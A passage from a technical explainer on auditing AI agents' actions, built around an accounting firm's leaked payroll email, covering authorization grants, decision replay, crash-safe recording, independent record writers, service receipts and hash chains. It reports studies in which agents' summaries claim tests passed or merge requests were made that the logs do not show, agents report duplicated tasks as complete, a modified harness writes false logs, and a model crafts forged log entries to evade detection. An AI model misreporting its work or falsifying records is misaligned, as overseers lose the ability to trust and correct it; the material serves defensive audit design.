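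The confirmation for tx-23 shows only that the agent's own interface logged a click under Alvarez's account, which does not establish approval. Kasselman (2026), in a draft on agents' permissions that an IETF working group has since adopted, states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorisation server. One way to do this is to send a request to the user's phone, which the user can approve or deny without the agent handling any credentials.

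A grant may still be too broad. As Kasselman explains, an ordinary access token typically works for many transactions, so a thief who finds one in a log file could use it to make a larger payment. The draft recommends exchanging the access token, inside a service, for a *transaction token* tied to details such as the amount. The transaction token becomes useless if anyone alters those details. But the draft's minimum list of audit fields includes neither the arguments nor the policy version, so a system could enforce the right amount without recording it.

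Suppose the authorisation server had recorded only that Alvarez approved "one email by the document agent". That record would be the same whether Alvarez approved the exact email that went to the press address, or approved a different email and the agent sent this one instead. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that no amount of care by the auditor can make up for the missing detail.

The server's entry is the same in both histories, and so is the gateway's, because the gateway handles only the delivery. The agent's log can be the same too, since the agent or the team running it may record an approval that nobody gave. An auditor who reads identical records must reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, so an auditor who never wants to be wrong can't return it in either history.

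Corollary 2 of the paper covers policies that require a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect. If the independent records don't show such an approval for some action, no sound rule can conclude that the policy was followed. The proof assumes that the independent systems record accurately and that the agent's side can't alter their records. The corollary gives only a necessary condition, so a firm may still lack the evidence to show that it followed the policy, even if the records show such an approval for every action.

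P-7 allows one grant to list several documents for one recipient, because people who had to approve every email separately might soon click without reading. An auditor can still check each email against the list.

The auditor's check also depends on which arguments the policy names. P-7 covers the recipient and the attachment but not the message body. An agent could attach an approved file, paste the salaries into the body and still comply.

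### Recomputing the decision

A bound record shows what the gate decided, but the gate may have misapplied its policy. Romanchuk and Bondar's law P-1c therefore requires that somebody can work the decision out again later, which they call *replay*. Leaving out the time indices, it reads:

```
WitnessBind(w, d, act) ⇒ Replay(policy_version, ctx_abs, w) = d
```

Here `ctx_abs`, the "context abstraction", is the part of the situation that the institution has declared relevant to the decision. For the 14:02 email, an investigator would fetch version 7 of the outgoing-mail policy, apply it to the recorded arguments and inputs, and expect to get ALLOW.

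If replay gives a different answer, the gate malfunctioned, somebody changed the record or the policy, or the gate relied on something the record omits. For example, if the gate also counts how many emails the agent has sent that day, replay will sometimes fail until engineers add the count to the recorded inputs.

However, a system can satisfy P-1c as written without recomputing anything. `Replay` takes the record w as an input, and w already contains the decision. A program that only prints the record's `decision` field would pass for every record, including those where the gate ignored its policy.

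Deleting that one field before replay isn't enough, because other fields can give the answer away, such as a reason for refusal or a note that the action ran. A sound version would name the permitted inputs in advance and define replay as applying the policy to them:

```
WitnessBind(w, d, act) ⇒ Evaluate(policy_version, inputs(w)) = d
```

In this formula, `inputs(w)` contains only facts that the gate had before it decided, including the action's arguments. To test whether a replay program recomputes the decision, an engineer can copy a record, change ALLOW to REJECT and run the program on the copy. A real replay still returns ALLOW, which exposes the mismatch, while a program that only reads the stored answer returns REJECT.

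Salfeld-Nebgen's design comes close to the repaired version. Its example policy for releasing software is a short list of conditions, including at least 80% test coverage, two approvals and no critical vulnerabilities. A third party can check the signatures on the attested facts and reapply the conditions.

Clifford is more cautious about replay in general. The Testimony Record distinguishes *verified* checks, which a reader can settle from the record alone, from *attested* ones, which the reader must take on the system's word. A claim of replay must name the software and version used, but it still counts as attested because nobody can confirm from the record how that software behaves. An outsider who has the policy and can run it independently has less need to rely on the system's word.

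Replay also works only for rules that give the same result each time. If the gate relies on a judgement from a person or a language model, the record has to store that judgement as an input. An investigator can then check how the gate used the judgement, but can't repeat it.

Romanchuk and Bondar limit their claim to the gate's decision. Replay doesn't reconstruct the model's internal states or the process that produced its output. They also argue that when a system's hidden states multiply faster than an observer can record its behaviour, different hidden states will eventually produce the same visible history. Replay also doesn't test whether the inputs are correct. If the payroll list is mislabelled "year-end paper", the policy will return ALLOW every time.

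### Rejected actions

P-1 has two further gaps, and both concern the decision to reject.

The formula requires *a* decision from D, and REJECT belongs to D. Suppose the gate rejects the email to the lawyer and records the rejection properly, but a fault lets the message out anyway. A decision exists and a record binds it to the email, so the firm has complied with P-1. Two companion laws, on passing through the gate and on the order of record and effect, accept any decision as well. Romanchuk and Bondar can hardly have intended this, and the repair is short:

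```
ExternalEffect(act, s, s′) ⇒ ∃ w ∈ W : Decide(ALLOW, act) ∧ WitnessBind(w, ALLOW, act)
```

A delivered email with only a REJECT record would then break the law. Releasing a message from quarantine would need a new decision. Clifford's format has a related rule that no entry may show an action as both refused and executed. Any reader can check this from the record. However, the system itself records whether the action ran, so the check finds contradictions in the record but can miss an email that was sent undetected.

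The other gap is that P-1 doesn't cover rejections that worked. It applies only to actions with a boundary effect, and a blocked email has none, so a gate could discard every such rejection and still comply. Elsewhere, Romanchuk and Bondar describe the gate as recording the decisions it issues, which suggests a wider duty, but the law doesn't state one.

The omission matters in cases like the one from Nian and colleagues, in which the agent changed a blocked email and tried again, because the gate could discard its record of the first attempt. The law should cover every decision:

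```
Decide(d, act) ⇒ ∃ w ∈ W : WitnessBind(w, d, act)
```

The record of a rejection needs the same argument hashes as that of an approval, so that the reviewer can see whether the agent changed the recipient, an attachment or the text between attempts. The reviewer needs both messages to see how the text changed. Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs from the log but lets a firm keep them in a separate system with its own access controls, linked to the record by its identifier.

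Both drafts treat refusals as worth recording. Clifford requires a reason for each one. Sharif offers nine standard reason codes, such as a missing permission or a sanctioned recipient. Sharif also requires a denial to be recorded before execution, since a denial logged only afterwards is no evidence that anything stopped the action.

### What the approver understood

A perfect record of the 14:02 email could connect Okafor's account to grant g-118, and the grant to four exact files. It would not show that Okafor opened the files, or even that Okafor was the one using the account. The proof of Corollary 2 assumes that an approval from a logged-in account comes from its owner, and Clifford classes the source of an approver's name as something a reader has to take on trust.

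*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* says that its method cannot establish understanding, intent or legal responsibility, even when every record is present. This limit applies to both of Alvarez's emails. The grant for tx-19 proves approval of a particular file and recipient, but Alvarez may have misunderstood the file. Tx-23 had no valid grant, but Alvarez may have read the message carefully and wanted the press to have it.

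A firm can reduce the uncertainty by also recording what the approval screen displayed. If Okafor's screen showed a preview of the salaries, the firm has grounds to ask why Okafor approved the email. If it showed only "4 documents", the approval is weak evidence that Okafor knew about the payroll list. In either case, an investigator would still have to question Okafor.

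## Must the record exist before the action takes effect?

A gate could write a perfectly bound record of the 14:02 email at 14:10. But if its server crashed at 14:05, the lawyer would have the payroll list and the firm would have no record. Romanchuk and Bondar rule out this arrangement with the law P-1b, which adds a condition to P-1:

```
ExternalEffect(act, s, s′) ⇒ ∃ d ∈ D, w ∈ W : Decide(d, act) ∧ WitnessBind(w, d, act)

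∧ Atomic(d, w, act, s, s′)
```

*Anchoring* a record means adding it to an append-only store. `Atomic` fixes the order Decide, Anchor, Effect. It requires all three to happen as one indivisible step, and no effect may come before its record.

Romanchuk and Bondar treat recording before the action and doing both in a single step as parts of one requirement, and they sum up the law as a claim about order. But doing both in a single step is much harder than getting the order right. Suppose the gate anchors its record at 14:02:06 and sends the email a second later. The order is right, but a crash during that second would leave a record of an email that was never sent.

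A firm can meet both demands if the effect and the record are in the same database. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that stores a request's identifier in the same database transaction as the effect, so a crash leaves either both or neither. The accounting firm could use this design to add a tool to its agent's list.

The gate can't do the same for the email, because the record goes into the firm's database and the message goes to a mail server that the firm doesn't control. A crash between the two steps can leave a record without an email if the gate writes first, or an email without a record if it sends first. For a transfer, a bank might offer to hold the money until the firm confirmed its record, but the network could lose that confirmation, and the bank wouldn't know whether to pay. Shaw (2026) makes the same point in *No Decision Without a Record* about a gate and the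 software waiting for its answer, where no protocol can combine saving the decision and learning of it into one step over an unreliable connection.

The firm can still meet the demand that the record come first by having the gate write the record and wait until it is safely stored before handing over the message. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, follows this rule for everything that leaves its process, though according to its documentation, an effect and the record of its result "remain two operations".

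### Safely stored

A database can confirm a write before the data reaches the disk. Shaw tested how this affects Oathpost, a gate that saves each decision in a database before answering. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off the gate and the services it depends on, or filled its storage. A separate checker compared the answers clients received with the stored records and found no answer without a record.

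Shaw then switched the database to report success early and crashed it five more times. Records of seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared, at least one in each run. The usual integrity check still passed every time, because the missing records were the newest and losing them only shortened the log. So the guarantee depends on both a database setting and the order of steps in the gate. Shaw built both the gate and the checker, ran everything on one laptop, and did not test a power failure.

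Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that every design must choose whether to answer before or after saving the record, because a system that answers before saving anything cannot guarantee that the evidence survives a crash. Beshane's prototype therefore issues signed receipts with a field showing the caller whether the record had reached storage.

### Three crashes

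Suppose the firm's gate does everything in the right order, and its server crashes while handling the 14:02 email.

| Moment of the crash | Email | Record | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anchoring | Not sent | None | Nothing from the witness records; the agent's own log may show a request |
| After anchoring, before the effect | Not sent | ALLOW | The gate allowed the email, which may or may not have gone |
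| After the effect, before confirmation | Delivered | ALLOW | The gate allowed the email, which may or may not have gone |

The first crash does no harm. The other two leave identical records, but the lawyer receives the payroll list in only one of the two cases. A reviewer who takes every ALLOW as proof that the email was sent will therefore sometimes be wrong.

In the 70 runs, Shaw counted 287 requests for which a decision was stored but the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 for which the decision arrived after the client library's two-second deadline. A client that refuses to act without a timely answer would have carried out none of these calls. Shaw concludes that the log lists decisions, not executions.

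### Intent, outcome and "unknown"

Databases have long used *write-ahead logging* to recover from crashes. As *LogAct* (2026) explains, the database logs a description of each change before making it, so after a restart it can finish or undo whatever was in progress. *LogAct* adapts the idea to agents but points out that their actions have no predefined undo, so a firm can see from the log that it was about to send an email but can't use the log to recall it.

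What the firm can do is keep two records, one of the intent and one of the outcome. The witness record from the last section, wr-2208, already holds the intent. After the crash, the restarted gate could add:

```
{
  "record_id":   "wr-2209",
  "outcome_of":  "wr-2208",
  "action_id":   "mail-0931",
  "outcome":     "UNKNOWN",
  "reason":      "gate restarted before the mail server replied",
  "recorded_at": "2026-02-10T14:06:40Z"
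}
```

An explicit UNKNOWN is better than a missing entry because a reviewer who sees it knows to check the lawyer's inbox. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of rules for the software that runs an agent's tools, likewise says the log should mark an interrupted call's outcome as unknown and include a warning to check before repeating it. *Janus* narrows the uncertainty by saving another record, RELEASING, immediately before it delivers an effect. If that record is missing from an intact log, *Janus* never delivered the effect.

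Someone still has to decide whether to send the email again. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares two runs in which an agent had to pay eight coworkers $200 each. In both runs, the first payment went through but returned an error. In one, the agent checked its payments, saw that the $200 had been sent, and moved on to the other seven coworkers. In the other, it paid again without checking, so the first coworker got $400.

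Checking whether a request took effect before resending it doesn't always prevent duplicates. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves this by comparing two situations that look the same to an agent whose request has timed out. In the first, the network lost the request, and in the second, the request is still on its way. An agent that is sure to finish the job in the first situation must resend within some time T. If the original request in the second situation takes effect later than T plus λ, where λ is the delay before an effect shows up in searches, the agent's search finds nothing there either, so it resends and the recipient gets two emails.

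The remedy is a request identifier, usually called an *idempotency key*. The sender attaches the same key to every attempt, and the receiving service carries out each key's request at most once, so the agent can resend until it gets an answer. In Li's tests of nine models, offering a key on every action that changes something cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, so an agent's own report is a poor record of the outcome.

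The firm's `action_id` could serve as the key, but only if the receiving service honours it. Li's simulated mail service doesn't accept keys and can't unsend an email, and sent emails take two minutes to appear in a search. In such cases, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has the workflow stop and ask a person to find out what happened.

Keys alone don't establish what an interrupted call did. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted agents' tool calls and replayed them. Across 200 crash-and-replay pairs, the full system never repeated an effect, while each simpler version repeated 117. When Xu turned off *reconciliation*, the step that establishes what the interrupted call had done, there were still no duplicates, but all 100 crashes known to have followed an effect stayed ambiguous. The lawyer wouldn't receive a second copy of the payroll list, but the firm still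 wouldn't know whether the first had arrived.

### When the log is down

If the gate can't save records, the firm can block the agent's actions until the log is back (*fail closed*) or let them go ahead and record them later (*fail open*). Shaw tested both through Oathpost's client library. The database, the gate or its cache was down for part of each run. Agents set to fail closed had 364 calls refused and ran none without a recorded ALLOW. Agents set to fail open ran all their calls, and for 168 of them the library wrote a *gap marker*, a local note that the call ran without an answer from the gate. For 65 of those 168 calls, the gate also recorded a decision, because it finished after the client had stopped waiting.

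The library saves the gap marker to disk before the call runs, but this design still breaks P-1b because there may be no decision for the marker to record. An agent that fails open in this way loses both the check on its actions and the evidence.

The two policies also affect different people. Blocking harms the firm and its clients, because the year-end papers arrive late and someone may miss a filing deadline. Late recording puts the risk on people like those on the payroll list, who had no say in the choice and may find no evidence of what happened to their data. This is a good reason to block actions that nobody can undo, including emails, until the record exists. Oathpost fails open by default, so an operator has to change that setting to get the stronger guarantee.

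Blocking every action until its record exists would also be a mistake. An agent that warns bank customers about fraud may do more harm by staying silent for an hour than by sending a few unrecorded warnings. Shaw describes another system, Tracekit, that decides whether to block separately for each class of tool. A firm that allows late recording also needs a deadline for the missing records.

Under Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, removing a tool or credential counts as structural expansion, so P-1b requires a record first. Read literally, this would stop the firm from revoking a misbehaving agent's mail access in an emergency if the log was down. Blocking the agent at the gate wouldn't help if it had found a way around the gate. Revocations should be an exception that can take effect immediately and be recorded afterward.

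### The price of waiting

*Auditable Agents* reports that checking and recording a tool call before execution takes a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Nian and colleagues take this figure from a test of 1,000 consecutive calls on Aegis, a firewall that intercepts each call and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The slowest 5% took at least 14.7 ms and the slowest 1% at least 23.1 ms, whereas a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. In separate tests, Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

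The 8.3 ms includes extracting the call's arguments, a network round trip, classifying the risk and evaluating the policy. Aegis also produces signed records, but Nian and colleagues don't list saving them to disk among the timed steps. *Janus* counts what appears to be the same system among those that let an action take effect without waiting for its record to be safely stored. The 8.3 ms is therefore good evidence that checking takes little time, but weaker evidence of how much time obeying P-1b would add.

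Beshane measured how long saving a record takes. With four threads on an Apple laptop chip, a signed record took a median of 0.14 ms when the prototype left it in the operating system's memory and 16 ms when it waited for the disk write. In Shaw's system, saving the record took about 13 ms, or 45% of the server's time per decision at low load.

An accounting firm would never notice such delays. They matter more for a customer whose agents are very active, because each record in Shaw's design has to wait for the one before it. One customer's log handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays became serious, or about five million a day if they arrive evenly. Distance between the gate and its database also slows decisions. With an extra 50 ms in each direction, the gate delivered only about one decision a second.

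Some designers have nevertheless decided not to wait for the record to be saved. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts the time needed to save each decision at about 1 ms and leaves this step out of the present design as too slow. The same design spends about 358 ms per call on a safety check that uses a language model, so another millisecond seems a small delay to accept for evidence that survives a restart.

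### What a proof can guarantee

A formal proof can cover every possible run of a system, which no crash test can do. Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, prove a property they call *justified dispatch*, where dispatch means starting a tool operation. In their model, a dispatch requires the following condition to hold:

```
G(C, S) = (all eight guards hold) ∧ (¬NeedHuman ∨ χ) ∧ active ∧ (n_t < L_t)
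```

C stands for the fixed rules and permissions, and S for the current state. The guards check things like the caller's authority, the argument types and the resources the tool may touch. χ is true if a person has approved this operation, n_t is the number of tool calls used so far, and L_t is the limit on calls. When the condition holds, the system builds a *witness*, which contains the request, the guard results, the approval state and the call count as they stood just before dispatch.

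By the theorem, every dispatch in every finite run has a valid witness of this kind. The proof goes step by step. The model has eleven rules for moving from one state to the next, and only one can start a tool. That rule requires G and builds the witness from the same state, and no rule can change C. Each step therefore preserves the property, whatever the language model outputs.

This looks like P-1b, including the single-step requirement. But the single step covers the decision and the start of the operation, both inside the institution. Lo and colleagues state that it is not a transaction shared with the outside service. They also assume that nothing crashes and that the log loses no entries, which rules out all three cases in the crash table. If a tool returns an unknown outcome, their model marks the run as failed, and they warn that the effect may have happened anyway.

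The theorem also does not establish "the truth of an unverified runtime record", as Lo and colleagues say. It shows that a system following the eleven rules would build a correct witness, but a faulty gate on a real server could write "all guards passed" without running any of them, and its record might look exactly like a valid one. Lo and colleagues checked a finite version of their model by computer, and the checker caught all ten versions they had deliberately weakened. They have not proved the running software correct, and treat it as something to test.

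## Who should write the record?

At the accounting firm, the decision gate would normally write the record of the 14:02 email. A faulty gate can write a false record that looks valid, so an investigator needs to know who wrote it and what that writer could observe.

At least five parties could write one. The table lists them roughly by their distance from the agent.

| Writer | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify the record |
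|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | What it was trying to do | Most of its individual steps | The agent |
| The software that runs the agent | Each tool call, with its exact arguments and result | What other programs do later as a result | Whoever controls that software |
| A gateway run by the operator | Each message that passes through it, and the decision about it | Anything that leaves by another route | The operator's administrators |
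| The operating system of the owner's machine | Programs, files and network connections on that machine | What happens on other machines | Anyone with full control of the machine |
| The service that receives the call | The request that arrived and what the service did with it | The policy, the approval and the agent's reasons | The service |

Further down the table, the agent generally has less influence over the record, but the record also contains less about why the agent acted.

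### The agent's own report

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short summary, which may be all that its user reads. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with logs of the agents' actions in 5,115 sessions of real software development. On average, a summary left out 90.6% of the agent's actions.

Much of this omission is unavoidable. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. The study matched each claim to at most one action, so a summary with four claims about 59 actions would leave out at least 93% of them even if it was accurate. The result shows that a summary can't replace a log, but not that agents hide things. Summaries were also only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

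The claims the summaries did make are more worrying. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of them by hand and found supporting actions in the log for only 36. They drew the sample from several categories of claim, so this isn't an error rate for summaries in general. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a request to merge its code, but its log contained no command to create one. The study doesn't establish whether any agent intended to mislead.

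Summaries also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, but it suggests that summaries are least reliable when something unplanned has happened. All the sessions involved coding agents, and 83% came from one product, so the figures may differ for an agent that handles email.

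A faulty or compromised agent can also omit, alter or invent entries in its own traces, as Figuera points out.

### The software that runs the agent

The *harness*, the software that calls the model and runs its tools, usually writes the log. Its log is better evidence than the agent's summary because the harness handles each tool call directly. The log can also expose tool calls that the model claims but never made, as the receipts in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* do.

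None of this helps if the harness writes something false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with aider, a coding tool. They gave aider's log a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. They then modified aider to write a false log while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph saying it had rerun the tests and they had all passed.

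The hash chain verified for all 28 logs, as expected, because a chain protects whatever the harness writes, true or false.

A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. Every harness has to call a model and act on a machine, so Dai and colleagues recorded both the traffic with the model and the programs and files on the machine. They then compared this record with the harness's own log. Anything found only in the outside log was an omission, and anything found only in the harness's log was an invention.

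Those 28 were easy cases, because the researchers knew what was false. In a harder test, they settled their rules for comparing logs before making 84 new runs with three harnesses and altering copies of 66 of the logs. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used new wording but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log. After the first round of attempts, the researchers changed one line of the rules to fix them, and the new version caught every attempt in the second round.

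Reading the harness's log carefully is a poor substitute for a second log. In a separate test with 115 altered logs, the best AI reader noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered logs. A human panel noticed 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Logs can also lose entries without sabotage. In one set of runs, the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out 37 of the 412 tool calls that its model sent. In most of these cases, the model had sent several calls at once or used an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. SWE-agent refused the calls without logging them or its refusals. An investigator may need those missing entries for the same reason as the gate's records of rejected emails.

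None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model assessed the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company also found none that keeps such a record.

The outside log has limits too. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the traffic log doesn't contain it. For that result, the outside log holds only the program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The method also assumes the operator is honest, because the operator keeps the outside log and could rewrite it.

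The model provider's own copy of the traffic is one check on the operator. For the 84 runs, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the outside log exactly. When they later tested two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls. A provider that keeps such copies can serve as an independent writer of the record. For the 14:02 email, however, its copy would show the model's request to send the message but not whether anyone sent it.

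### A gateway run by the operator

A firm that sends all its email through one gateway already has a second log of the emails its agent sends. In the case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the agent's log for March is signed and hash-chained and passes both checks. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log shows four from the same account. Someone with only the agent's log would have had no reason to look for the fourth.

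The gateway can't show who sent a message. If the message is missing from the agent's log, the agent may have bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The paper recommends that the gateway also record which program submitted each message.

A gateway that only delivers mail can't write the record in place of the decision gate, because it has neither the policy nor the decision. Someone still has to choose where to put the decision gate.

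*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes that a separate program write the record when the agent needs a credential. The program keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs the agent's requests to outside services. It records every request it signs or refuses, so it can cover many services without watching each route to them. It doesn't handle actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file. The harness may report those, and the log labels them as reported by the harness. Each signed request includes a hash that commits to the log so far, which gives the outside services evidence that could expose later changes to the log. Ganesan hasn't yet built a full version.

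All these writers belong to the firm, and whether this is a problem depends on who is relying on the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* treats the gateway as independent if it is outside the control of the team that runs the agent. This is a reasonable standard for the firm's own investigation, since the agent's team can't edit the mail log. But both teams work for the firm, and the same director may have authority over both, so the client whose payroll list leaked has a reason to want a record that nobody at the firm could have changed.

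### The owner's machine

Someone who runs an agent on a home computer may have no IT department or provider to keep a log. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that such people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what an agent does on their hardware. Zhang's system for providing this record, PunkGo, is described as a "sovereignty kernel".

PunkGo is an ordinary program that runs on top of the operating system, so calling it a kernel is misleading. An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls files, memory and devices, and other programs have to go through it to use them. The agent runs a command itself and then submits a description of it to PunkGo, including hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of the description but not whether the command ran or whether the hashes match any real data. Zhang says plainly that the system records what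 agents claim to have done, although Figuera describes it as observing every action at the kernel level.

PunkGo's record is closer to an agent's own report than its name suggests, because an agent that emails a file without submitting the action leaves no entry. Its advantage over an ordinary report is that an agent can't alter an entry after submitting it. This adds little overhead. The median action takes at most 1.3 ms to process, and a proof that a log of 10,000 entries contains a particular one takes 448 bytes.

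PunkGo also keeps no permanent record of the actions it rejects. In one test, 15 permitted actions produced entries and five forbidden ones produced none. Zhang calls this a deliberate trade-off and suggests logging rejections as an option.

Anyone with full administrative rights can stop PunkGo and rebuild its log. On a home computer, that person is usually the owner. The log may therefore help the owner check on an agent, but anyone who distrusts the owner would need other evidence.

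Other systems record from inside the operating system's kernel. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, which safely runs small programs inside the kernel, to capture an agent's encrypted traffic and its system calls, which are requests to the kernel to open files, start programs and so on. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows where this approach can lose track of an agent. In its example, an attacker gets an agent to write a harmful script and schedule it to run every hour. An hour later, the computer's scheduler, rather than the agent, starts the script, which connects to the attacker's machine.

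The harness's log contains the attacker's request but not the connection it later led to, which appears in an ordinary system log without the request. *AgentSight* misses the connection because it follows only the agent and the programs that the agent starts. AgentLoupe labels each prompt to the model and attaches that label to any file the agent writes as a result, and to any program that later opens or runs the file. The label linked the connection to the request, even though the agent itself hadn't made the connection.

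AgentLoupe added at most 8% to the time taken by three coding tasks. But Bao and colleagues tested its tracing on only two attacks and haven't measured how often it links unrelated events or misses real links. A kernel can't record what a remote service does with a request. The method also requires control of the machine, which a firm doesn't have if another company hosts its agent.

### The service that receives the call

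Sello, the protocol that Figuera proposes, is meant for owners in that position. Suppose the accounting firm pays a software company to host its document agent. The firm is the agent's owner and the company is its operator, and the firm wants a record that the company can't alter. When the agent sends the email to the lawyer, it presents its authorisation token to a commercial mail provider, so the mail provider would write the receipt. (The lawyer's own mail server never receives the token.)

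The protocol uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the firm's public key but only the firm's private key can decrypt it. It works as follows:

1. The issuer of the agent's token puts the firm's public key in the token and signs it.
2. The mail provider checks the token's signature and takes the firm's key from it. The company can't substitute its own key, because the signature would no longer match.
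3. The mail provider sends the email or refuses to, then writes a receipt. This contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the request and the result, the outcome and the time.
4. The provider encrypts the receipt to the firm's key, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public log, which is append-only and which independent cosigners help to keep honest.
5. The firm computes the hash of the token and searches the log for entries with that hash. It checks that the log contains the receipt, looks up the provider's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

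Neither the agent nor the software company can forge a receipt, because neither has the mail provider's signing key, but a thief who stole that key could. Once the theft is known, the registry lists the key as revoked from a certain time, and the firm rejects any receipt that entered the log after that. The firm relies on the log's clock because the thief could put any time in the receipt. The firm also has to trust whoever runs the registry. For now, the registry is a single signed file, which Figuera calls a stopgap.

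A receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the email's size, because it contains hashes instead of the message. On a laptop, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 ms to create a receipt and 0.28 ms to verify one. The test used a stand-in for the public log on the same machine, so these times don't include sending the receipt over a network. The mail provider could send the receipt in the background after answering the agent.

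Romanchuk and Bondar require a record before the action, but a receipt comes after it, so the gate still has to write the earlier record.

### Objections to receipts

The largest obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera makes this point and puts adoption in 2026 at zero, but suggests this might change if regulators required receipts, payment systems refused to settle transactions without them, or customers paid more for services that issue them.

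Each option has problems. The EU rules that Figuera cites cover the logs of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them, whereas Sello would need rules that place a duty on the outside services that agents call. Payment systems could have influence, but only over services that take payments through them. The third option depends on customers already valuing receipts, which Figuera expects to take time.

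Ganesan avoids part of the problem by building on login and authorisation methods that services already use, reasoning that nobody will adopt a design that requires every service to change. But the program that writes the records runs on the operator's side, so it is not independent of the operator.

A receiving service could also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened. Figuera replies that a real task often involves several services, so a false receipt would lack matching receipts from the others. This could work for a purchase involving a shop, a bank and a courier, but it is little help with the email to the lawyer, which may produce only one receipt.

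A service could also *replay* an action by issuing a second receipt for something that happened once. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same service, token, action type and hashes, and the same time to the nearest second. But the service chooses the time it writes in the receipt, so a dishonest service could avoid the rule by writing a different time. The rule could also merge two separate but identical payments made within the same second. A better test would use an identifier from the firm's gate, such as the `action_id` in its witness record. Sello lets services add their own fields, so the mail provider could copy `mail-0931` into the receipt. A second receipt with the same identifier would then count as a duplicate, whatever its stated time.

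Encryption hides the contents of a receipt but not the hash of the token or which service signed the receipt. Anyone who has the token can compute that hash and find every receipt connected with it. Each service the agent has presented the token to can do this, so the mail provider could learn that the same agent also uses a particular bank. Figuera requires tokens to be too random for strangers to guess, but this doesn't stop a service that already has one. The firm could limit the leak by getting a separate token for each service.

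Finally, the mail provider doesn't know why the agent chose the payroll list, which policy the firm applied or whether anyone approved the email. Figuera accepts this and expects owners to keep recording the agent's prompts and stated reasoning with ordinary monitoring tools, and to compare those records with the receipts. Some calls will also have no receipt, or one that the log fails to return, so a missing receipt is weak evidence that nothing happened.

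The firm therefore needs both its own record of the decision and someone else's record of the email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and comparing the two sets of records routinely. The second writer can differ by class. For example, a bank's statement could serve for payments, while the firm's mail gateway might be enough for routine email until mail providers issue receipts.

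The client would still have to take the firm's word for its policy and its approval, but it helps if the firm signs its records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions, which commits it to their accuracy. If the firm gives the client a signed record that lists three attachments, but the lawyer received four with the same email, the firm can't plausibly deny that it made the false statement.

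## How is later tampering with records detected?

A record of the 14:02 email is of little use if somebody at the firm can change it after the lawyer complains. In an ordinary database, anyone with full administrator rights could edit the record to list three attachments instead of four and leave no trace. The methods below make such an edit detectable, but they can't prevent it or reveal an email that nobody recorded.

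### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each record also covers the hash before it:

```
C_n = H(C_{n−1} ‖ X_n)
```

X_n is the nth record, C_n is the hash stored with it, and ‖ means joining two strings. For the first record, C_0 is a row of zeros. Each hash therefore depends on every record so far.

Suppose the email is the second of four records. The table uses invented and shortened hashes.

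| Record | Stored hash | Correct hash after the edit to record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier paid | 4be1 | 4be1 |
| 2. Email to the lawyer | 90c7 | 17fa |
| 3. Tax form filed | e25d | b803 |
| 4. Client's report sent | 3a96 | 6cd0 |

If the manager edits only the content of record 2, the record no longer matches its stored hash, 90c7. Replacing that hash with the new one, 17fa, moves the mismatch to record 3, whose hash was computed from 90c7. But the manager can recompute the hashes of records 2, 3 and 4, which needs no secret and takes a fraction of a second. The new chain then passes every internal check. Deleting record 4 is even easier, because the first three records are still a valid chain.

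A hash chain alone can look stronger in tests than it is. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports tests that edited a log of 10,000 agent records at ten positions, one at a time. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits, missing only the one to the last record, which no later hash covers. The edits evidently left the later hashes unchanged, since an attacker who recomputed them would have avoided detection at every position. In the same tests, the chain never detected a second, internally consistent version of the log.

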